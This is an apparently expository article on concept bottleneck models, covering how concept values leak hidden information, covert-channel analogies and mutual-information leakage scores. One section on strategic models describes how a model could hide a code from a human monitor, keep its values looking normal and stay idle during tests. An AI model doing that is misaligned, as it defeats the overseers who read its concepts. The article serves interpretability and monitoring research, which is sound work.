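# Hidden information in concept bottlenecks: covert channels, their capacity and their detection

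## What a concept bottleneck is and what it means to monitor one

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its decision in two steps. It first turns the input into a set of values with names that people understand, such as "has a hooked beak", and then computes the decision from those values. In the standard example, the model looks at a photograph of a bird and estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape. From those 112 numbers, it picks one of 200 species. A person can look at the attributes to see why the model answered "black-billed cuckoo", or correct a mistake about the beak and see whether the species changes.

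Someone overseeing a machine's decisions can rely on the attributes to explain a decision only if they carry no information beyond what their names describe. A number labeled "hooked beak" can also vary with the species or the background of the photograph, and the second step can use that variation even though a reader would take the number to describe only the beak. Long before these networks existed, researchers in computer security and information theory were studying how much information a sender can hide this way, and whether a reader can detect it or a designer can prevent it.

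### Encoder, head and training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its usual form. An encoder g maps the input x to a vector of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a head f maps that vector to the decision, ŷ = f(ĉ). The vector ĉ is called a bottleneck because the input reaches the decision only through it. Each training example consists of an input x, the correct decision y, and a vector c of concept labels that people supplied.

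There are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the labels c from x, the head learns to predict y from the true labels c, and the two meet only at test time. Sequential training starts with the same encoder but trains the head on the encoder's actual outputs, so the head can adapt to whatever quirks those outputs have. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

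L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y penalizes wrong decisions, L_C penalizes wrong concept values, and the weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not mean anything; as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model. For a monitor the important feature of joint training is that errors in the final decision flow back into the encoder. The concept values then come under pressure to be useful to the head, which is not quite the same as pressure to be true.

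On the bird task, the independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues misidentified the species 24.0% and 24.3% of the time, respectively. The error rate was 19.9% for the joint model and 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training. Joint training therefore improved species accuracy by about four points, while average concept error barely changed, at 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the other two schemes. These figures don't show whether the gain came from better concepts or from information that the concepts do not name.

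It also matters whether the head receives hard or soft concept values. Hard values can only be 0 or 1, while soft values can be probabilities or other real numbers. The usual way to make a soft value hard is to round it at 0.5, as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) does. The sequential and joint bird models passed on logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. A soft value of 0.83 may reflect only uncertainty about the concept, but it can also carry more information than a yes or no.

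### The bird data

Much of the evidence about concept models comes from one dataset, CUB, so its peculiarities matter. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid online workers to mark 312 binary attributes in each photograph. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly color, which has 15 options. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them by a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, all of them get that label. They then dropped attributes that too few species had, which left 112.

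The vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels, even if the wing is out of sight in some of them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the voted labels with the original per-image ones and finds that they agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. An encoder that matches the voted labels 97% of the time therefore cannot be working from the visible attributes alone, and must be using other cues to fill in what is typical of the species. The paper also reports results for classifiers trained only on the per-image attributes. The best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time, less than half the accuracy of the joint model. A gap that wide needs an explanation, even though Saralajew and colleagues do not call 37.5% an upper limit, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels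 leave out finer differences visible in the photographs.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen one, keeps the other values fixed, and reruns the head. It can correct a mistaken concept value or test the stated reasons for an answer. If the answer is supposed to depend on the beak, changing the beak value should change the answer.

In a second task, Koh and colleagues grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Here the procedure simply replaces predicted concept values with true ones, and doing this for just two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird task takes more work because the head takes logits as input, and a logit has no true value to copy in. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training distribution if the attribute is absent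 and to the 95th if it is present. They change related attributes together, such as all the wing colors, and only where the photograph shows the relevant part of the bird.

Interventions can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with very little weight on the concepts, giving it the true concept values slightly increased its error. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as η(S) = R_S − R_∅, the expected loss after the correction minus the expected loss before it. A positive η is a warning sign of hidden information, but not proof of it. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when two attributes differ, and the encoder gets both attributes wrong. The two errors cancel, so correcting only one of them makes a correct answer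 wrong, even if the concept values hide no information.

### Sender, receiver and monitor

We can describe the model as a communication channel in which the encoder is the sender, the head is the receiver, and the concept values are the signal. The monitor is a person or program that reads the signal to judge the model's reasons. The encoder and head can develop a shared code through training, but the monitor has only the concept names with which to interpret the signal.

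Suppose there are four species and a single concept, "hooked beak". Species A and B have hooked beaks, and C and D have straight ones. The encoder outputs 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. A monitor correctly reads these values as hooked, hooked, straight and straight, but the head can use the exact values to tell all four species apart. This is a covert use of the concept values, because the monitor can see them but the concept's name doesn't describe the information that separates A from B or C from D. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers. Training can encode that information in the value for tumor grade, and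 then a clinician who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumor's grade.

A bypass is a different failure, because the information reaches the head without crossing the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes such models as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the input that the head receives alongside the concepts. Designers often add a bypass on purpose, because a concept list rarely covers everything the task needs. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the extreme case where one extra neuron holds the label. The concepts then play no part in the decision, even though the head may be a linear formula that anyone can inspect. They test how much a model relies on a bypass by replacing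 its contents with a value unrelated to the input and counting how often the decision stays the same.

Looking for hidden content in the concept values will not reveal a bypass. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an architecture called ECBM scores almost exactly zero on two standard leakage measures because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A diagram of the network does not always show whether there is a bypass either. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a pair of vectors plus a score. The head takes a blend of the vectors as input, while people normally read the score. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' decisions from the scores. For a monitor who sees only scores, the vectors act as a bypass, even though the architecture labels them with the concept's name.

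An encoder may also simply make a mistake, such as recording a straight beak as hooked, and the head may then name the wrong species. The bottleneck still works as intended, because the recorded value is the actual reason for the wrong answer. The monitor can compare that value with the photograph, correct it and get a better answer.

### Leakage without a leaker

Leakage is any information in the concept values beyond what the true concepts contain, intended or not. In the experiments on concept models, it arises without being intended. Parisini and colleagues explain that storing extra information in the concept values lowers the training loss, because the head can use it and it barely worsens the concept scores. Gradient descent learns such codes as it learns any other useful feature. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, even necessary, when the concept list is incomplete.

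A model is strategic if its choice of concept values depends on what the monitor would notice. Leakage from ordinary training isn't shaped to avoid detection, so it may leave visible marks, such as extra clusters of values where a clean concept would give only two. A strategic model could choose a code that keeps the distribution of values looking normal. It could also leave the channel unused during every test and use it only when something was at stake, so measuring its past behavior would reveal little about the channel. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because training that penalizes a model each time a monitor spots a leak favors codes that the monitor misses, even if the model isn't strategic.

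### Two older problems

Both halves of this difficulty have precedents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and reserved "covert" for paths not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. In the broader sense, a covert channel is any use of a permitted or overlooked path to carry information that the policy does not allow. This includes encoding data in the bill and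 putting unnamed content in concept values.

Two of Lampson's remarks apply almost unchanged to concept bottlenecks. The first is that a customer has evidence when a program computes the wrong result, but usually sees no sign when it leaks. An ordinary error about a beak and a code hidden in the beak's value differ in the same way. The second is that the sure remedy is to let the customer determine what goes into the channel, for instance by computing the bill from a published price list. Lampson called this masking. In a concept model, a person would set every concept value by hand, which closes the channel within the bottleneck but means that the person does the encoder's work. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

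In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may exchange messages only if the warden can read every word. A year later, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how to hide a single bit in such an exchange. The sender has two secret encryption keys, which turn the same message into two different ciphertexts, and the public decryption key turns either one back into that message. The sender uses the first key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The warden decrypts the ciphertext, finds the expected text and concludes that the message hides nothing. This is true of the text, because the hidden bit is in the choice of key. The receiver knows both keys, encrypts the text both ways and sees which version arrived.

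The bit lies in the choice between two forms that the warden treats as the same, just as a monitor reads both 0.9 and 0.8 as a hooked beak. Simmons's warden would have to break a cipher to find the bit, but a monitor with access to an ordinary concept model's head can feed it 0.9 and then 0.8 and see whether the answer changes.

### Measuring information

Putting numbers on any of this takes four quantities from information theory, all in bits.

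Entropy, H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)), measures how uncertain Y is before anyone observes anything. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates it with colored marbles, but the same calculation applies to bird species. Four equally likely species have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Two hundred equally likely species have an entropy of about 7.6 bits.

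Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the average amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A. The true concept "hooked beak" narrows four equally likely species to two, so I(C;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The encoder's values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 each identify one species, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 2 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the task as this excess, I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y) for some concept i.

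Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|G) = H(A|G) − H(A|B,G), measures how much B reduces uncertainty about A when G is already known. In the example, knowing the true beak leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the encoder's value removes it, so I(Ĉ;Y|C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the size of the hidden message. If the encoder misread beaks at random, the quantity would be zero, so it is a reasonable way to tell noise from a code. But it can also be positive when there is no code. For example, if bad light spoils the photographs of one species in particular, the encoder's genuine misreadings also carry information about the species.

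The same quantity shows when leakage can help a model predict the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the input adds little or nothing about the answer once the concepts are known. Verghese and colleagues call a set incomplete when H(Y|C) > 0. The second condition is broader because it also counts uncertainty that the input cannot resolve, which leakage cannot reduce. In CUB, completeness depends on which labels are used. Each species has a different set of voted attributes, so these attributes determine the species and H(Y|C) = 0. The per-image attributes are not enough to identify the species in most photographs.

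A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its input and output, over all the ways a sender might use it. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives the capacity as 1 − H(p) for a binary value that noise flips with probability p. With one flip in ten, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per use, but a sender who transmits a 1 only a tenth of the time gets 0.21 bits through. Mutual information therefore describes what a trained encoder happens to send. A strategic sender may change codes after the test, so the number to bound in that case is the capacity.

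*Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) gives a form of the data-processing inequality in which I(A;B) ≥ I(A;C) whenever C depends on A only through B. In other words, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let S be any fact about the input, such as whether the cancer has spread. In a model without a bypass, S can influence the decision only through the concept values, so I(S;Ĉ) ≥ I(S;Ŷ), meaning that the concept values reveal at least as much about S as the decision does. A monitor who reads the concept values at full precision has, in principle, all the information the head has, but this is not guaranteed in a model with a bypass.

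The inequality also limits a monitor who rounds each value to a yes or a no, because rounding is a form of processing. Such a monitor cannot get more information than the head receives. In the four-species example, the head gets 2 bits and the monitor gets 1. Rounding the values before they reach the head gives both 1 bit, but the model can then no longer distinguish A from B.

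## How extra information gets into concept values

Neither term of the joint loss limits the extra information a concept value can carry, so training keeps any that improves the decision more than it worsens the concept scores.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

The four species from the beak example show how lopsided this trade is. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.99 for the hooked-beaked species A and B, and 0.01 for C and D. The usual concept loss, cross-entropy, is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the encoder gives to the correct value. Here it is about 0.015 bits per photograph. The head can use these outputs to separate hooked beaks from straight ones, but not to separate the two species that share a beak shape, so its loss is 1 bit.

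If the output for B falls to 0.95 and the output for C rises to 0.05, the average concept loss goes up by about 0.03 bits. The head can then separate all four species, so the loss on the decision can fall from 1 bit to nearly zero. With a weight of λ on the concept loss, the change lowers the total loss if λ is below about 34. A smaller shift, from 0.99 to 0.98, does so for any λ up to about 136. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knee x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

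In principle, no finite λ rules out such a code, because a smaller shift always reduces the penalty. In practice, a head needs large weights and long training to use very small differences, so a high λ still helps.

The encoder can also spread the code over several concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. The encoder can give fur a slightly higher value than tail for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs. The head can then identify the animal by comparing the two values, even though each looks unremarkable by itself.

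The way designers choose λ can add to the problem. Koh and colleagues looked for the highest task accuracy among models whose concept accuracy stayed high. Concept accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff a value falls, so 0.95 and 0.99 count as equally correct, and a model can use the difference between them to encode extra information without being penalized.

Parisini and colleagues plot the effect on a task with just two concepts. They generate each input, a list of seven numbers, from hidden variables, and define the concepts by whether two of those variables are positive. The label is "yes" if at least one concept is true, which makes the task a logical OR. They then compare the values for concept 1 in three models:

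- In a hard model, whose encoder never learns from the label, the values gather near 0 and 1 as the true concept's do, apart from a peak near 0.5 where the encoder is unsure.
- In a soft model with λ = 1, the distribution has extra structure, and the value for concept 1 also varies with concept 2 and with the label.
- In a soft model with λ = 0.01, the distribution looks more like the label's than the concept's. The value now strongly predicts both the label and concept 2.

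With a cutoff of 0.5, the first two models have essentially the same concept accuracy.

In this task, the two concepts determine the label, and a weighted sum is enough to compute it. Extra information can still help because the encoder sometimes gets a concept wrong, and the model then has another way to predict the correct label. Parisini and colleagues separate concepts-task leakage, which is extra information about the label, from interconcept leakage, which is extra information about the other concepts. They suggest that interconcept leakage can work as error correction.

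### The demonstrations of 2021

Two short papers from 2021 showed that leakage happens in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-ray task with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck, trying each concept in turn. For comparison, they built a "concept oracle", a head that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The root mean square errors were as follows.

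| Model | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept did almost as well as a joint model with ten, and far better than the true value of that concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training had left no bottleneck. The sequential models also had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues described them as similar to the oracle, reasoning that a sequential model's encoder has no incentive to learn about the grade. The gap is small compared with the joint model's, but the true concept values can't account for it.

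The same paper used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output, to see what the bird encoders respond to. In both independent and joint models, the value for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the value for "leg color" did not depend on the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not suit concept models well, but the voted labels could plausibly explain the result, since an encoder can predict them correctly by recognizing the species.

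A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage does not require joint training. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a head given the true concept values could only guess. They trained the encoder on the concepts first, without access to the task, and then trained the head on the encoder's probabilities. The head reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

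The extra accuracy came from differences in how far the digits lie from the encoder's boundary for 4s, because the encoder's probability for "is a 4" depends on that distance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which the soft value is σ(wᵀx), where wᵀx is the input's position along a direction w and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since σ preserves order, the soft values separate the labels if position along w does. Rounding the soft value to 0 or 1 keeps only which side of the boundary the input is on.

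Mahinpei and colleagues then tested concepts with no meaning. They divided the space of images with random planes and defined each "concept" as the side of a plane on which an image falls. With one such concept, a head predicted odd or even with 59% accuracy from soft values and 56% from hard ones. With a hundred, it reached 92% and 78%, compared with 99% for a network given the pixels. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter to the task. The accuracy gap between soft and hard values is more informative, and it grew from about 3 to 14 points as concepts were added.

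### Sufficient but not minimal

The digit experiment is hard to explain by incentives, because none acted on the encoder. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a more general account using two terms from statistics. A concept value is sufficient if it keeps all the information that the input holds about its concept, and minimal if it also keeps nothing else. Minimality requires I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = 0, where Zⱼ is the value for concept j, Cⱼ is the true concept and X is the input. Anyone who knows the true concept then learns nothing more about the input from the value.

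The standard objective includes a concept loss that pushes each value toward sufficiency, but nothing that pushes it toward minimality. Almudévar and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, a single value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. A real number has enough digits to do this. For example, the first decimal digit could be 9 for a hooked beak and 0 for a straight one, and the later digits could encode the whole photograph with little effect on the concept loss.

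Their experiments found nothing so extreme in trained models, but they did find information irrelevant to the task. In one dataset of simple rendered objects, they left orientation out of the concept list and chose a task that did not depend on it. They trained one classifier to predict orientation from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the bottleneck's values. Adding the values from a standard concept bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network. In a second dataset, the figures for an object's vertical position were 7.4% and 11.3%. The concept loss reduced the irrelevant information by about a third to a half relative to the ordinary network, but the rest remained because nothing in training removed it.

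Minimality is stricter than it may appear. When a beak is in shadow, even a concept value that correctly expresses uncertainty about the beak reveals something about the lighting. Almudévar and colleagues show that training permits leakage, but the model's design determines how much information leaks and whether the head uses it.

### What makes a model leak more

Parisini and colleagues varied the design one factor at a time on three synthetic datasets and two real ones, the bird dataset and a set of skin lesion images. They measured leakage with scores based on mutual information.

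Weak concept supervision affects leakage most directly. Leakage fell as λ, the weight on concept supervision, rose, but it leveled off above zero at a minimum that depended on the type of model. Raising λ further could do harm. On one synthetic task, models with λ at 10 or more reached 90% accuracy in only three of five training runs, and on another, leakage rose again.

Supervision can also be weak because the labels are poor. Expert concept labels are expensive, so many recent models get theirs from vision-language models, which match images with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared several such models on three datasets. The machine-made labels could differ considerably from expert ones, and the accuracy of the learned concepts did not correlate strongly with their quality on other measures,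 including leakage. As an example of how an accurate concept can still leak, the paper describes a classifier of celebrity photographs that stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young" because the team helps it predict that the person is male.

Leakage also depends on the form of the concept values. Parisini and colleagues used binary concept annotations, while their models expressed concepts as probabilities or logits. At low λ, leakage was about equally high with either form. With logits, however, raising λ reduced leakage less, and the minimum leakage was significantly higher. The beak example suggests why. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by only 0.04, but the corresponding logits are about 4.6 and 2.9, a gap that a simple head can easily use. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar effect on an artificial task where the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. A sequential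 model reached 95.9% with unbounded concept values and 89.5% when they restricted the same kind of output to the range from 0 to 1.

When a concept set is incomplete, the decision lacks information that the encoder has. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes-or-no facts and a label that is "yes" when at least two are true. They gave the bottleneck only two of the facts. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, the third fact does, so predictions from the two alone can be right at most 75% of the time. A network trained on the true values of the two facts reached exactly 75%. The joint concept model exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or lower, and each of its two values partly predicted the missing fact. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabeled value to the bottleneck to hold the third fact, but training did not reliably put it there,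 and the named values still carried information about one another.

Larger tests show the same effect. Parisini and colleagues deleted a good share of the concepts from each of their five datasets and trained soft models at three levels of λ. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations. At low λ the models were about as accurate as before, because leakage made up for the missing concepts, while at high λ their accuracy dropped. Results from Almudévar and colleagues suggest how much leaked information can contribute. On one dataset, standard concept models identified an object's shape 99.9% of the time, but two variants whose heads receive only binarized concepts did so only 24.2% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that concept sets are usually incomplete, since concept labels are costly and designers rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need.

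A head that is too simple can also encourage leakage, even when the concepts are complete. Designers often choose a linear head, which adds up weighted concept values, because people can read its weights. But no weighted sum can express "exactly one of these two attributes is present". The encoder can work this out from the image and pass the result along by shifting a concept value. The head's formula is still readable, but the encoder now does part of the reasoning, where the monitor can't follow it. When Parisini and colleagues modified three tasks by adding terms that their linear heads could not fit, leakage increased in seven of nine combinations, and strong concept supervision generally failed to offset it. They also note that an incomplete concept set and an overly simple head produce much the same symptoms, so a high leakage score does not identify the cause.

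Havasi and colleagues add that most encoders predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. If an image could show either a cat or a lizard, rounding the two concept probabilities may give an animal with both fur and scales, or with neither. A head that receives the unrounded probabilities can learn what their combination means. This helps the model, but it makes the head depend on how one particular encoder assigns probabilities instead of on the concepts.

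### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models give every concept far more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced them to keep accuracy high when the concept set is incomplete. For each concept i the encoder computes two vectors from the input, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function turns the pair into a probability p̂ᵢ, and the head receives the blend

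ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

The concept loss applies only to p̂ᵢ, so the vectors can hold anything that helps the decision, as long as the scoring function can still recover the concept from them. With 16 numbers per vector, the size Parisini and colleagues used, the head receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird attributes.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended the vectors to carry extra information. They conjectured that vectors would get around the information bottleneck by preserving more of the input, and they considered meaning beyond the concept labels an advantage, though it is a disadvantage for a monitor. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves the accuracy of these models essentially unchanged, so their decisions can hardly depend on the named concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports that they leak roughly twice as much information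 about the task as a plain concept bottleneck, though this comes from a single training run. Almudévar and colleagues found that on one dataset the embeddings held more task-related information from outside the concept list than an ordinary network did, but on another they held slightly less than a plain bottleneck.

This information can remain after an intervention. Setting p̂ᵢ to 1 makes the head use only ĉᵢ⁺, but the encoder computed that vector from the same photograph. To make the models respond well to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replace some p̂ᵢ with the true concept during training. When a p̂ᵢ is replaced, the task loss adjusts only the vector that matches the truth, which can make that vector more informative about the label than its partner. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, including the birds. A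 later correction may then improve the answer partly because it brings in the more informative vector, and not only because it gives the model the right concept value.

Stronger supervision can make these models look cleaner than they are to a monitor who reads only the scores p̂ᵢ. As Parisini and colleagues increased λ and the rate of random corrections, extra information disappeared from the scores, but the vectors came to hold more information about other concepts.

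### Whether separate models learn the same code

If the encoder and head develop a private code during joint training, a head from another model should be unable to decode it. One researcher tested this on the bird data, using the original per-image labels instead of the voted ones, which leaves more to gain from leakage. Joint models classified the species correctly about 70% of the time and sequential models about 40%. When the researcher replaced the predicted concepts with annotated ones, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the sequential ones, which suggests that the joint heads depended on something other than the concepts.

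The test used two joint models that started from the same pretrained image network but had different random starting values in their concept layers. The researcher trained them separately and fed one model's concept values into the other's head. Throughout training, the heads worked almost as well with the other model's values as with their own. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to one model weakened the match but left accuracy well above that of a sequential model. Training the two models with very different weights on the concept loss weakened the match much more.

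Most surprisingly, a sequential head trained only on the outputs of a sequential encoder did better with concept values from joint encoders. The joint encoders had apparently changed the conditions under which they marked a concept as present, in ways that helped the head identify the right species without retraining. For example, an encoder might mark black wings as present for a crow whose wings are out of sight.

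A hidden code therefore needs much less coordination than the sender-and-receiver picture suggests. Simmons's prisoners had to share secret keys before they could communicate. Here the shared pretrained network seems to replace the keys, because it makes some ways of storing the extra information easier to learn than others. Models trained from scratch did not share a code in this way, but they were so much less accurate that the comparison is weak. Other results suggest that the extra information goes mainly into low-entropy concepts, such as attributes that few birds have, which otherwise carry little information. The joint encoders differed most from the sequential one on these concepts.

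Replacing the head, or training it separately from the encoder, may therefore fail to break a code. The same regularity could help a monitor, who might train a second model from the same pretrained network and use its head to interpret the first model's values. But the codes were not identical. Even when two models had the same settings, a small classifier could tell which encoder had produced a set of concept values at least 82% of the time. These preliminary experiments used one dataset and did not establish how far the pattern extends to other tasks or architectures.

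In all the training described here, the loss depended only on the task and the concept labels, and nothing in the input indicated whether anyone was reading the concept values. The leakage measured in these experiments therefore does not show how much information a strategic model could hide.

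## Measuring leakage in trained concept models

A model can predict every concept correctly and still base its decisions on other information. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered scenes in which six yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the object is small, determine which of 12 classes a scene belongs to. The weight λ on concept supervision was 0.1 for one model and 0.01 for the other. Both models scored 1.000 on concept accuracy and on the task. The researchers then replaced all six predicted concepts with the true ones. The model with λ = 0.1 still classified every scene correctly, but the model with λ = 0.01 got only about a third right.

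The predicted concepts already matched the true ones after rounding, so the replacement changed only the part of each value that rounding removes. The head of the weakly supervised model must have relied on that part. Parisini and colleagues summarize the damage in an intervention score,

S_int = A_ref − A_true,

where A_true is the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the true concepts, and A_ref is the accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts. Using A_ref as the baseline keeps the score from blaming leakage for errors that come from a head too simple for the task. The two 3dshapes models score 0.000 and 0.674.

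The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a finer measure of concept quality, was also 1.000 for both models, so it would not have distinguished them. AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher value than a random image without it. In a second pair of models, trained on small numerical data, concept accuracy was 0.993 and 0.995, and the more accurate model had the worse intervention score, 0.301 against 0.000.

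### Two scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues propose to measure the extra information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the predicted and true values of a concept reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how strongly two predicted values depend on each other with how strongly the true concepts do:

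ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

A model's overall scores are the averages over concepts and over pairs of concepts.

We can compute both for the four bird species if we add a second concept, "black wings", that is true of A and C. The encoder outputs a clean value for the wings but still hides the species in the beak value.

| Species | Hooked beak (true) | Beak value | Black wings (true) | Wing value |
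|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The species has an entropy of 2 bits. The true beak reveals 1 bit of it and the predicted beak value reveals 2, so CTL for the beak is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The predicted wing value reveals no more than the true wings do, so its CTL is 0 and the average is 0.25. The true beak and wings are independent, but the predicted beak value identifies the species and therefore the wings, so the two predicted values share 1 bit. Their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

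CTL is cut off at zero because a predicted concept can also carry less information about the label than the true one, which indicates poor concept learning, not leakage. But losses and leaks can cancel within a single value. Suppose the value labeled "hooked beak" actually encoded the wings. It would carry 1 bit about the species, exactly as much as the true beak, so its CTL would be zero even though none of that information concerned the beak. The two measures need to be read together, because the error would show up in concept accuracy, where the value would be wrong for half the species.

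Parisini and colleagues rank one model as leakier than another if one of its two scores, CTL or ICL, is higher with high statistical confidence and the other is also higher or at least compatible. The rule cannot rank the models if CTL is higher but ICL is lower. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the formulas can differ. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides the excess shared information by the entropies of the predicted values alone. If two true concepts always agree and share 1 bit, while their predicted values always agree and share 2 bits, the original formula gives 2/2 − 1/1 = 0 and this version gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

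### Comparison with the impurity scores

An older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), uses small neural networks instead of mutual information. For each ordered pair of concepts, a network learns to predict the true concept j from the model's value for concept i, and its AUC goes into a matrix π(ĉ,c). A second matrix, π(c,c), holds the same AUCs for predictions from the true concepts. The score is the scaled distance between them,

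OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ,c) − π(c,c)‖_F,

where k is the number of concepts and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the 112 bird attributes this means training 12,432 networks. A companion, the niche impurity score (NIS), tests whether groups of values predict a concept that none of them is supposed to represent.

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on hard models, which they take to be free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL stayed close to zero, but OIS was about as high as for some models that leaked badly. OIS also varied too much between repeated evaluations of the same model to separate the pairs described above. Its formula is likely to give a positive score even without leakage, because squaring counts shortfalls as well as excesses and prevents random errors from cancelling. NIS was high for every hard model and tended to be lower for models that leaked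 more. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still relies on OIS and NIS to show that a training method reduces leakage, but given these results, low values of either are weak support for that claim.

The premise about hard models is a little too strong. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) points out that hard concepts can leak too, though less. Rounding does not remove the information that an encoder's mistakes reveal, as in the earlier example of badly lit photographs.

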